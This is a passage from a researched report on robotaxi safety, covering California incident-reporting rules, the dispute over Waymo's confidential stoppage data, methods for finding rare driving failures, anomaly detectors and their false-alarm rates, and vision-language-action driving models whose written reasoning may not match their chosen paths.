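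The system failure report may miss functional insufficiencies, where nothing malfunctions but the software is not good enough for the situation. If a test driver grabbed the wheel because the car was heading for wet concrete, the old rules required a report. Under the new ones, the company could argue that it need not report the event because nothing had malfunctioned. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the definition of a system failure also covers "degraded" performance. If it does, California has given up one of its few sources of information about these failures in testing.

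Notices of noncompliance began on 1 July 2026. An officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company has to pass it on to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly paper points out that it is unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. A low count could therefore mean good driving, few police officers nearby or notices that never reached the DMV.

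The first quarterly reports from commercial fleets were due by 30 September 2026, but no immobilisation data appear to be public as of early December. This may be the usual delay, since the DMV announced its last disengagement reports nearly 12 weeks after the period they covered. The next quarterly reports are due on 31 December.

### The dispute over confidential stoppage data

Robotaxi companies send the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses them, quarterly reports of all their stoppage events, including those that end without a retrieval. Waymo claims confidentiality for its stoppage data.

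At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. Cindy Reyes, who works for a union that represents ride-hailing drivers, challenged the claim, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026) then gave companies until 30 January to file a formal motion to keep their answers confidential. Waymo published its totals that day. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it was not giving up its claim over the quarterly reports.

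San Francisco argues that stops on public roads are basic facts that cities need for emergency planning. Without times and locations, the city can't tell whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations, on bus routes or around the company's depots. It wants the CPUC to decide in advance which kinds of data are public, starting with stoppages. It fears a repeat of its experience with ride-hailing companies, which have fought over similar claims for more than a decade.

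Waymo does not explain in its filing what a competitor could learn from the data. Presumably the number of stops would suggest how often the cars need help, and a map of the stops could show where the company sends its fleet. Exact times and places might also expose passengers' journeys.

Waymo's better argument is that raw counts can mislead. It says the total number of stops during the blackout does not show how they affected traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car really needed help. The county's transport authority did later mistake the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. But publishing more detail would correct such mistakes better than keeping the data secret. If Waymo reported how long each stop lasted and whether the car was in a traffic lane, readers could tell a wait at a busy merge from a blocked street.

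Keeping the totals secret seems hard to justify. Waymo has already published them for the worst day on record, and Hubbard reported state data showing that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. The case for protecting precise locations is stronger, though the city could still review them privately with the company, as it has proposed. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, companies' quarterly filings to the CPUC may omit individual fields or entire tables while officials consider confidentiality claims.

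In July 2026, stalled Waymos added to the gridlock at San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to have companies share live operational data with city officials, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Dispatchers could use a live map of stalled cars to send a fire engine down another street, but a quarterly spreadsheet would arrive too late for that. The city could also keep the data and compare them with its 311 and 911 calls to measure how many incidents its record misses.

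## How developers search for rare failures in advance

An incident report helps a company only after a car has failed on a public road, but developers can also look for failures beforehand. They analyse on paper what could go wrong, search recordings of past drives, simulate unusual scenes and stage some of them on closed courses. No method finds every failure, so developers also have to decide how much searching is enough.

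### Known and unknown hazards

The main standard for this work is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448. It covers functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA used for the cars' trouble at emergency scenes. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, if nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded road, or in the car's performance, if it is meant to stop but detects the water too late. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics.

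ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows about it | A shallow puddle on a slow street | Deep water on a fast road, once a car has got stuck there |
| The developer does not know about it | An odd scene that the car would happen to handle well | Fresh concrete behind cones, perhaps, for Cruise before August 2023 |

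Developers try to discover unknown hazards, then change the car or its operating limits until the known hazards are acceptable. According to *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards group ASAM, they need evidence that the car behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unsafe situations that nobody knows about. The developer has to justify what counts as sufficiently unlikely.

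Fixing a rare failure can be harder than finding it. Earlier incidents had already shown that self-driving cars could get stuck in floodwater and obstruct firefighters, but the companies had not dealt with these hazards well enough.

### How "proceed slowly" becomes unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards on paper. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), it is based on the idea that components can interact unsafely and cause an accident even if none of them fails. Analysts start with a description of the system and produce a list of unsafe commands, their possible causes and the rules that would prevent them.

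In a hypothetical analysis of flooded roads, the analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as a drowned passenger, a wrecked car or a blocked ambulance. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the car entering water it cannot cross or stopping where it blocks the road.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands the car and what information comes back. The planning software commands the brakes, motor and steering, and receives information from the sensors. Remote staff can suggest a path, but they know only what the car sends them. A team at headquarters sets limits on the weather the cars can drive in, using forecasts and reports from the fleet.

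The analysts then consider each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check.

| How a command can be unsafe | "Proceed slowly" at a flooded road |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car enters shallow water at full speed and loses its grip |
| The software gives it, and it causes a hazard | The car drives slowly into water that is too deep or too fast |
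| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car slows only after its front wheels are in the water |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The car keeps creeping forward as the water gets deeper, or speeds up before it is out |

Finally, they look for causes. The software might give the command in deep water because it has no estimate of the depth, because it treats low speed as safe on any doubtful surface, or because it overestimates the danger of being hit from behind. A remote worker might also have approved the path from a dark camera image.

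The analysts could turn these causes into rules. For example, the car must not enter water unless it has evidence that the water is shallow enough, and it must keep checking as it drives and back out if the water gets deeper. The analysts would then have to examine stopping in the same way, because a car that obeys the first rule may stop in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine.

STPA's strength is that it makes analysts question commands that sound cautious. Its main weaknesses are that it does not estimate how often a hazard will occur and that it depends on the analysts' imagination. If none of them considers that the car might drive into wet concrete, the analysis will not include that hazard.

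System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is also poorly suited to software that learns to drive from data. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary STPA treats such a system as a single black box and mostly considers its operation on the road. Their version also covers how developers choose scenes, prepare data, and train and check the model. For floods, analysts might notice that the training data contain only puddles that drivers crossed safely, which could teach a model that slowing down is always enough. Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the hazards they identified, but they base this on their own case study of a motorway driving system.

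### Searching fleet logs

A fleet's recordings contain situations that no analyst would have thought of. The difficulty is finding them, because nearly all driving is uneventful.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers searched driving recordings to build a public dataset of rare driving situations. Software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in the recordings, so the researchers could write rules to find, for example, an emergency vehicle blocking the road or a uniformed person directing traffic. They also used Gemini to search for particular rare objects. People then reviewed the results.

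In a test on 6,391,012 miles of driving, roughly what Waymo's fleet now covers in a week, the automated search picked out 6,888 miles. Reviewers kept about 30% of these, or about 2,070 miles, which is 0.03% of the total. *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's web page for a competition based on the dataset, gives 0.003%, but the mileages support the higher figure.

The dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras and no lidar data. That makes about 22 hours, although the paper gives the total as 12. The researchers sorted the segments into 11 categories. They put flooded roads and roadside fires in the same category as animals and debris, and do not report how many segments show a flood.

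Scenes at the 0.03% threshold are not very rare for a fleet. That rate is about one mile in 3,100, so Waymo's cars would drive about 1,900 such miles a week. Some scenes in the dataset may be far rarer, but it mostly represents the more common kinds of rare events.

The search rules can only use what the software recognised, so they can miss the same hazards that other company logs miss. A text search for "wet concrete" might find a moment when the software mistook it for ordinary road, but somebody has to think of searching for it.

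The 30% figure measures how many of the search's results were useful, not how many long-tail moments it missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of the rejected miles. Even if they watched 10,000 miles and found nothing, the upper limit under the rule of three would be three long-tail miles in every 10,000. Across all the rejected driving, that limit would be about 1,900 miles, nearly as many as the search found.

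### What the long-tail scores measure

Xu and colleagues' dataset is also a benchmark. A program receives camera images, the car's recent movement and a general direction, and has to predict a good path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for each case of needless braking or inefficiency.

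A program whose path stays close enough to a rated path gets that path's score. If it strays farther, the score falls quickly:

score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, and the formula applies when d is more than 1. The lowest possible score is 4 out of 10.

Poutine, the best program in the 2025 paper, scored 7.986. In May, *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.079 for its larger model. In October, Seo and Joa reached 8.135, the highest published score, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path, and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning influences the path. This helps because the written reasoning is often wrong, and can lead to a bad path even when it seems right.

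Progress on the hardest scenes is less clear. *DriveMA*'s smaller model scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on "Spotlight", a set of hand-picked difficult scenes.

The scoring also allows too much error for some of the failures described earlier. For a car that starts at 25 mph or more, a program's position along the road can differ from the raters' path by 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. If the raters' best path stopped just short of a flood, a program could end up 7 metres into the water and still receive full marks.

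Another limitation is that the program's choices don't affect what happens next, because the recording continues unchanged. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation of the sensors would have needed too much computing power. A supplement to the paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), compares the scores with results from a simulator in which other road users react. The rater score matched the simulator's best path 82% of the time, against 51% for a common measure based only on distance from the recorded path. That is reassuring for ordinary traffic, but the simulator checked for things like collisions and leaving the road, and a car can drive into floodwater or over a fire hose without colliding or leaving the road.

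### Replaying and altering scenes

Developers can test a new version of the software in a simulation of a scene that an older version encountered on the road. This is a good way to check that a fix works, but the recording contains only what the sensors captured from the original route. If the new software steers somewhere else, a scene rebuilt from the recording starts to break down visually, according to Waymo (2026).

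Small departures from the recorded drive cause less trouble. Seo and Joa tested their controller in Alpasim, a simulator that rebuilds real drives and redraws the view as the car moves. The controller passed 262 of 300 ten-second scenes, and the original model passed 252. The difference could be partly luck, since each version drove each scene only once. A car passed if it caused no collision and stayed on the road, so driving into a flooded dip would presumably have counted as a pass.

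Developers can also look for weaknesses by altering recorded scenes. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes adding blur and haze to images, which made recognition software less reliable. It also gives examples of failures that depend on context, such as software that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Such tests reveal perception problems cheaply, but they don't show what the car would do next.

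A more ambitious approach is to let a program search for scenes that make the car fail. If engineers describe a flooded road by water depth, width, lighting, traffic and the car's speed, with ten possible values for each, there are 100,000 versions of the scene. The program tries a few hundred, picks those in which the car came closest to failing, and tries similar ones. It can find a combination that makes the car fail much faster than random testing can.

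The search program needs a measure of how close the car came to failing. Distance to the nearest object works for collisions but not for floods. Water depth at the front wheels would be better, but engineers have to think of measuring it. The search also cannot discover a danger outside the five features the engineers chose, and it may return scenes that would almost never occur.

### Generated floods and fires

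World models remove some of these limits. A world model is a program that has learned from video and other data how scenes look and change, so it can generate new ones. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind.

Engineers can give Waymo's model a written prompt, a layout of the road and its users, a path for the car to drive, or an ordinary dashcam video. The model produces matching camera and lidar data, which the driving software can process as if they came from real sensors. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a large fire, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model is built on Genie 3, which learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so it can generate situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered.

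Generating scenes is an advance over replaying logs because it lets a company test its software on many floods without waiting for real ones. However, Waymo's article gives no measurements of how well the software's behaviour in generated floods or fires predicts its behaviour in real ones, and no such results appear to be public.

The model's lidar predictions for floods may be poor, because water produces gaps and ghost points in lidar data and the model has few recorded floods from which to learn those effects. A video also does not show how deep the water is or whether it would move a two-tonne car. Someone has to decide how the car should respond in each generated scene, which is harder for an ambiguous flood than for one with furniture floating in it.

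A company could test the prediction with floods its cars have already encountered. Engineers would recreate each flood from its location and the weather, without using the car's own recording of the water, and run the software version the car was running that day. They would then count how often the simulated car did the same thing as the real one. Waymo has enough incidents from Atlanta and San Francisco to begin.

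The closest evidence is about training, not prediction. As described earlier, Xie and colleagues found that simulated roadworks were of little use alone but improved detection when combined with real ones. Generated floods may well help in the same way.

The San Antonio flood came two months after Waymo presented its model. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had tested a similar scene, or had found the fault but not yet repaired it, so the incident does not show that the simulated floods were unrealistic.

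### Closed courses and exercises

On a closed course, the water, cones and sensors are real. Engineers can fill a basin to a known depth and measure how far away the car is when it detects the water, which they can't do on a public road. Koopman objects that closed courses are expensive, do not scale and only test "things you have thought of". He makes the last objection to simulation too.

The number of runs is also small. If a car stops correctly at the basin 40 times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to that basin and similar water.

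Exercises with fire departments could expose the cars to situations that engineers would not think to script. Firefighters drag hoses across the road at odd angles, wave with one hand while holding a radio in the other, and change their minds. A drill in April 2023 revealed a serious fault, apparently by accident, when a Cruise car drove through the stream of a hose. No results from an exercise designed to test the cars appear to be public.

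A realistic test also has to lead to a fix that works. Austin's schools lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for testing, but Waymo's cars illegally passed more school buses afterwards.

### When to stop looking

Developers could always run one more test. A formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher can help them decide when to stop. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes the principle, which is that the chance of meeting something unseen depends on how many kinds of thing have appeared exactly once. If N₁ is that number and n is the total number of events:

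chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ ÷ n

If an event is the only one of its kind in the record, it would have surprised someone who had seen all the others. Such events make up N₁ ÷ n of the record, so this fraction is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

If a fleet has recorded 2,000 odd events, and 60 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next odd event is of a new kind is about 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. If the fleet meets one odd event per 10,000 miles and drives 6 million miles a week, it will have 600 odd events a week, about 18 of them of a new kind. The formula doesn't account for severity, so most of these may be harmless.

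The estimate depends on how engineers define a kind of failure. If every flood counts as "flooded road", only the first flood is new. If a flooded underpass at night is a different kind from one at noon, many kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a practical definition, in which a failure is new if the existing repairs would not have prevented it.

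Clustered events also distort the result. If engineers added the 1,593 stoppages from San Francisco's blackout to the record of the fleet above as separate events, the estimate would fall from 3% to 1.7%. The cars would seem much better prepared, although the engineers had learned about only one new situation.

Developers can also go wrong by checking the estimate every week and stopping as soon as it looks low. The estimate varies by chance, so they tend to stop in a week when it happens to be too low. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound that stays valid however often developers check it. They tested it on recordings of AI coding agents, not cars. Even a fairly weak guarantee, 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish.

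One example of a situation may also be too few for software to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the formula to estimate how much of a system's future work will involve situations it has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times.

### Why a new city breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate depends on future events coming from the same mixture as past ones, and a new city or season changes the mixture. Suppose the 2,000 events all came from dry months, and 10% of odd events in the next city involve floodwater. All of the floodwater events will be new at first. If the other 90% are new 3% of the time, the true chance that an odd event is new is 12.7%, about four times the estimate. The company could not predict this increase from the dry-month data.

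If the record includes some rain, engineers can correct for the change. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 events happened in rain, and that four of these were the only ones of their kind. That is 10%. In dry weather it was 56 out of 1,960, or 2.9%. If a fifth of the odd events in the new city will happen in rain, the corrected estimate is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.9% = 4.3%

Li and colleagues extend their bound in a similar way, but only if developers know how the mixture of conditions will change and the change is not too large. Developers cannot make the correction for a condition their cars have never encountered, because the record has no data from it to weight more heavily. So a company whose cars have never driven through a Texas storm season cannot rely on calculation to be confident about how they will perform in one. It can start in Texas with fewer cars, or keep them off the road in bad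 weather until it has a better record.

Software updates weaken the estimate, just as they weaken a clean crash record. Changes in the cars' surroundings can also weaken it, as Koopman (2025) notes in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman has argued since 2018 that developers cannot make driverless cars safe just by driving, finding failures and fixing them one at a time. He compares two imaginary worlds where an unsafe surprise occurs once per million miles and a company tests its cars for a billion miles. The last row of the table gives the Good–Turing estimate from his figures.

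| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds the company meets | All 100, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Surprises after it fixes every kind it met | Almost none | One per 1.01 million miles |
| Estimated chance, before the fixes, that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | About 99% |

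If there are 100,000 kinds of rare failure, fixing a thousand of them makes almost no difference. This is called a heavy tail, and it is a stronger version of the long-tail problem described in the first section.

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that the real world is like this. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person holding the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting a hand on it or a road worker about to turn the sign to "slow". He adds that retraining may fail to fix even a known problem, as with the school buses, and suspects that software trained as a single large network is especially hard to correct. He accepts that the goal is to catch enough cases, not all of them, but thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

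The best reply is that one repair can cover many kinds of surprise. A car that stops before any surface it cannot assess would avoid floods, wet concrete and perhaps open pits, including kinds its developers had never encountered. If each of the thousand repairs in Koopman's example also fixed 50 other kinds, with no overlap, about half of all surprises would disappear instead of 1%, leaving one every 2 million miles. Koopman partly agrees. He wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data would help, but that cars would also need to detect when they were facing a surprise.

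Waymo in effect replies with its world model, which generates driving scenes so that engineers can prepare for events before the fleet meets them. Koopman expects generated data to help but not to be enough. That seems the safer assumption for now, given the lack of evidence about how well performance in generated scenes predicts performance on real roads. But world models are improving quickly, and a model that can vary thousands of scenes in ways nobody specified weakens his older objection that simulation only tests what people have thought of.

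Another reply is that a surprise need not end in disaster, and Waymo's low injury rate suggests that its cars get through most surprises without hurting anyone. Koopman answers that a larger fleet cannot count on the same luck, because it will meet more of the surprises that could cause serious harm.

Companies could help to settle how heavy the tail is by publishing, for each city and software version, how many kinds of failure they had seen and how many of those only once, though none appears to do so. These counts would give outsiders a rough idea of which of the table's two worlds a company's cars were in, because the two would produce very different Good–Turing estimates from the same billion miles.

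Such a record would be more useful if it included minor events. A reader of Koopman's article, drawing on aviation, pointed out that for every Waymo that got stuck in floodwater, several had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. The company's logs include those crossings, which could show that its cars were entering water of unknown depth before one entered a creek.

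## What the car does when it meets something nobody foresaw

Developers cannot foresee every situation their cars will meet, however long they search. A car therefore needs to detect when a scene is unusual and respond in a way that does little harm even if its software has misjudged the scene.

### Scoring how unusual a scene looks

Software can compare camera images with records of normal driving and calculate an anomaly score, which rises as the scene becomes less like anything in the records. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

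*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a simple anomaly detector for self-navigating ships. The software turns each scene into a long list of numbers and compares it with lists from ordinary voyages. It raises an alarm if the closest match has a similarity below 0.7625, where 1 is a perfect match. In a small test with artificially added hazards, the software caught all of them and wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary images.

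A lower threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. Even a 4% false alarm rate is high, because the ship's software checks an image every one to two seconds and would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average.

Other programs score each part of an image separately. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of them, PixOOD, for onboard computers. PixOOD divides the image into small patches, compares each patch with typical examples of 19 familiar classes of things in city scenes, and gives a high score to any patch that fits none of them. This should work well for a sofa in the road, but probably badly for fresh concrete, which looks very much like road.

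### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually report two pixel-level measures. "FPR95" is the share of normal pixels that a program wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. "Average precision" (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A perfect program has an FPR95 of 0% and an AP of 100%.

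The best benchmark scores look excellent. The OoDDINO method ranks first in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), and *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an even lower false alarm rate for it on another benchmark. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar results for a program that filters its alarms by location.

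| Benchmark | Program | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | OoDDINO | 95.21% | 2.11% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | OoDDINO | 93.12% | 0.06% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Road-aware program | 92.83% | 2.89% |
| LostAndFound, road area only | PixOOD, small version | 87.46% | 1.81% |
| LostAndFound, whole image | PixOOD, small version | 0.20% | 70.49% |

The last two rows show the same program, PixOOD, run on the same images. Benchmarks of this kind normally score only the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, PixOOD raised so many false alarms over the surroundings that its results were far worse.

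A car could also ignore everything off the road, but it would have to find the road itself, without the human labels the benchmark relies on. This is hardest in a flood or at a building site, where the edge of the usable road is unclear.

The benchmarks are also small. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so a program can score very well on it without being tested on most kinds of road hazard.

Speed is less of a problem. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD's rate on a small onboard computer from about 4 images a second to 75, using images reduced to 640 pixels across. The LostAndFound scores, however, are for images 2,048 pixels across. On railway scenes at the lower resolution, the program's AP was only 39.51%.

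### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches every dangerous scene but wrongly flags one harmless scene in 10,000. In a million scenes, it raises one real alarm and about 100 false ones (999,999 ÷ 10,000). Only about 1% of its alarms are real, even though it misjudges very few scenes.

In general, if *p* is the share of scenes that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless scenes that it wrongly flags:

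chance that an alarm is real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When danger is this rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. If the detector caught only half of the dangerous scenes, there would be about 200 false alarms for every real alarm. If it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless scenes, as the ship's software did, there would be about 40,000 false alarms for every real one.

Whether 100 false alarms per real one is acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If each tenth of a mile counts as a scene, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week meets 60 million scenes. It would have 60 real alarms and about 6,000 false ones. If the cars stopped in their lanes at every alarm, they would needlessly block a lane about 6,000 times a week. If a remote worker spent a minute on each alarm instead, the false ones would take about 100 hours a week, less than the 168 hours needed to staff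 one position around the clock.

At a false alarm rate of 4%, the same checks would need about 238 people on duty at all times, more than three times as many as Waymo had worldwide in February. These figures are averages, but a storm could set off many alarms at once and overload the staff, as the blackout did.

Developers can raise the share of alarms that are real by using the detector in conditions where danger is more common. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous during a flash flood warning, about half of the alarms are real, as long as rain doesn't make the detector less accurate. Adding a second check that wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100 would also leave about one false alarm for each real one. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a dark patch of road could easily fool both.

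### Judging the action as well as the scene

An unusual scene isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a stop sign printed on a billboard is harmless unless the car brakes for it. Scenes made up entirely of familiar things can also be dangerous. A fire hose is an ordinary object on a fire engine, but a car should not drive over one that is full of water and lying across the road.

Some researchers therefore use vision-language models to check what a scene means. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) compared 33 of these models and found that making a model check a scene in structured layers raised the share of anomalies it caught by 18.5 percentage points.

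*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running such a model beside the main driving software. The model would check the scene once or twice a second and trigger a fallback if it detected a problem. Compressing the model and making other changes cut the time per check to about half a second, but with one compression method the model caught only 10.6% of anomalies.

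*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges whether a car's action suits the scene. A model uses the start of a video clip to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, against 74.5% for a model that judged the whole clip in one step.

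The monitor was much better at catching needless reactions than missed hazards. In one version of the test, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which a car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, which is far too slow for a moving car, but it could help engineers search recordings.

The monitor treats "continue" and "slow" as equivalent, so it would have flagged a car that slowed for floodwater and then drove on, as happened in San Antonio, only if the model's output had been "stop" or "wait".

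### Driving models that write out their reasons

In another approach, the driving software itself reasons about the scene in words. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a written explanation and a path for the car. The chip company NVIDIA has released a family of these models, called Alpamayo.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how an early version of its driving system works. A vision-language model first writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained the system on 700,000 video segments with such explanations, then rewarded it for sound reasons, safe paths and paths that matched the reasons.

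In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version that produced only a path. It had a close encounter in 3% of scenes, compared with 4% for the other version, but that difference is about one scene and could easily be chance.

The simulator was also a poor test of how a car should respond to the unexpected. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The researchers also left out any event in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, which would exclude a car turning back at a flood.

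Later models divide the work between large computers and the car.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Use | Published result or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, January 2026 | 10 billion | Training smaller models | None in the announcement |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, August 2026 | 34 billion | Training, labelling and evaluation on large computers | Simulator score of 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for a smaller predecessor |
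| Alpamayo 2 Edge, November 2026 | 2 billion | Driving, on a computer in the car | 160 to 190 milliseconds from image to path |

NVIDIA (2026) said at the January launch that its models would be used to train smaller ones and would not run directly in cars. This is still true of the largest model because of its memory needs, which were about 72 gigabytes in tests on a data-centre chip (NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super*, 2026). If the simulator score is defined as in the 2025 paper, that model drove an average of 1.5 km between failures in difficult scenes. Its lead over its predecessor is within the margin of error.

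Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 milliseconds to write an explanation of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, an explanation five times as long would take about a third of a second, during which a car at 65 mph would travel 10 metres. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that lengthy reasoning in words is too slow for real-time driving.

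Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing an explanation only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The speed in the table comes from that publication's AI-generated summary. Writing fewer explanations is sensible for routine driving, but if the model mistakes fresh concrete for ordinary road, it may also treat the scene as routine and skip the explanation.

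Other developers link the written reasoning to the car's path in different ways. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning, then builds the path from a fixed set of small movements. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes a numerical summary to a separate planner. Seo and Joa's controller, described earlier, adjusts how much influence the reasoning has.

There is little evidence from real roads. NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 through city streets without a human having to intervene, but it did not report the mileage, so readers cannot calculate how common failures might be. Waymo does not appear to have published how much its own vision-language model helps in rare situations.

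### Whether the reasons affect the path

A written explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with what the car does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models, including AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They changed the meaning of a model's explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model produce a path from the altered text. To account for the effect of wording alone, they compared the result with that of a paraphrase that kept the original meaning. Changing the meaning altered the path much less than blanking out the cameras did.

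*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The models that answered well were not consistently better at predicting how the car's path should change.

Given these results, an investigator should not treat a car's written explanation as a reliable account of why it drove into a flood. Training on explanations may still be useful, since Alpamayo-R1 left the road less often than the version without them.

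Training can strengthen the connection between a model's explanation and the path it chooses. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, its consistency score, which measures agreement between the two, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.85. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also rewarded a model for basing each step of its reasoning on the scene and the step before. In artificially altered rare scenes, their model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model. These results are promising, but agreement alone doesn't make a path safe, because the explanation and the path can both be wrong.

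Researchers are also trying to use the explanations as a warning signal. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks, while the car is driving, whether the planned path matches the stated reasons. *Lost in Fog* (2026) treats a change in the explanation as an alarm when noise degrades the camera images. Under mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of large path errors and went off falsely in 4.1% of normal cases. Under severe noise, it caught 63.3% and went off falsely in 27.1%.

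Most of these alarms were correct because large errors were common in the test. If only one scene in a million were dangerous, even the rates measured with mild noise would produce about 52,000 false alarms for each danger caught.

### When to stop

An alarm doesn't tell the car what to do. Suppose the car can either stop or go on. Let *p* be the probability that going on is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *S* the expected harm of stopping, including rear-end collisions and delays to other people. If going on does no harm when the road is safe, its expected harm is *p* × *H*. The car should therefore stop when:

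*p* × *H* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* ÷ *H*

The table applies this rule to three situations. The figures are invented, and one unit of harm is roughly a minor scrape. In the third, a fire engine is close behind the car on a narrow street, and an unidentified box is ahead.

| | Puddle on a quiet street | Flooded underpass | Street needed by a fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger (*p*) | 0.1% | 30% | 5% |
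| Harm if going on is dangerous (*H*) | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected harm of going on (*p* × *H*) | 0.01 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm of stopping (*S*) | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| Stop if *p* is above | 1% | 0.1% | 200%, so never |
| Better choice | Go on slowly | Stop | Keep moving |

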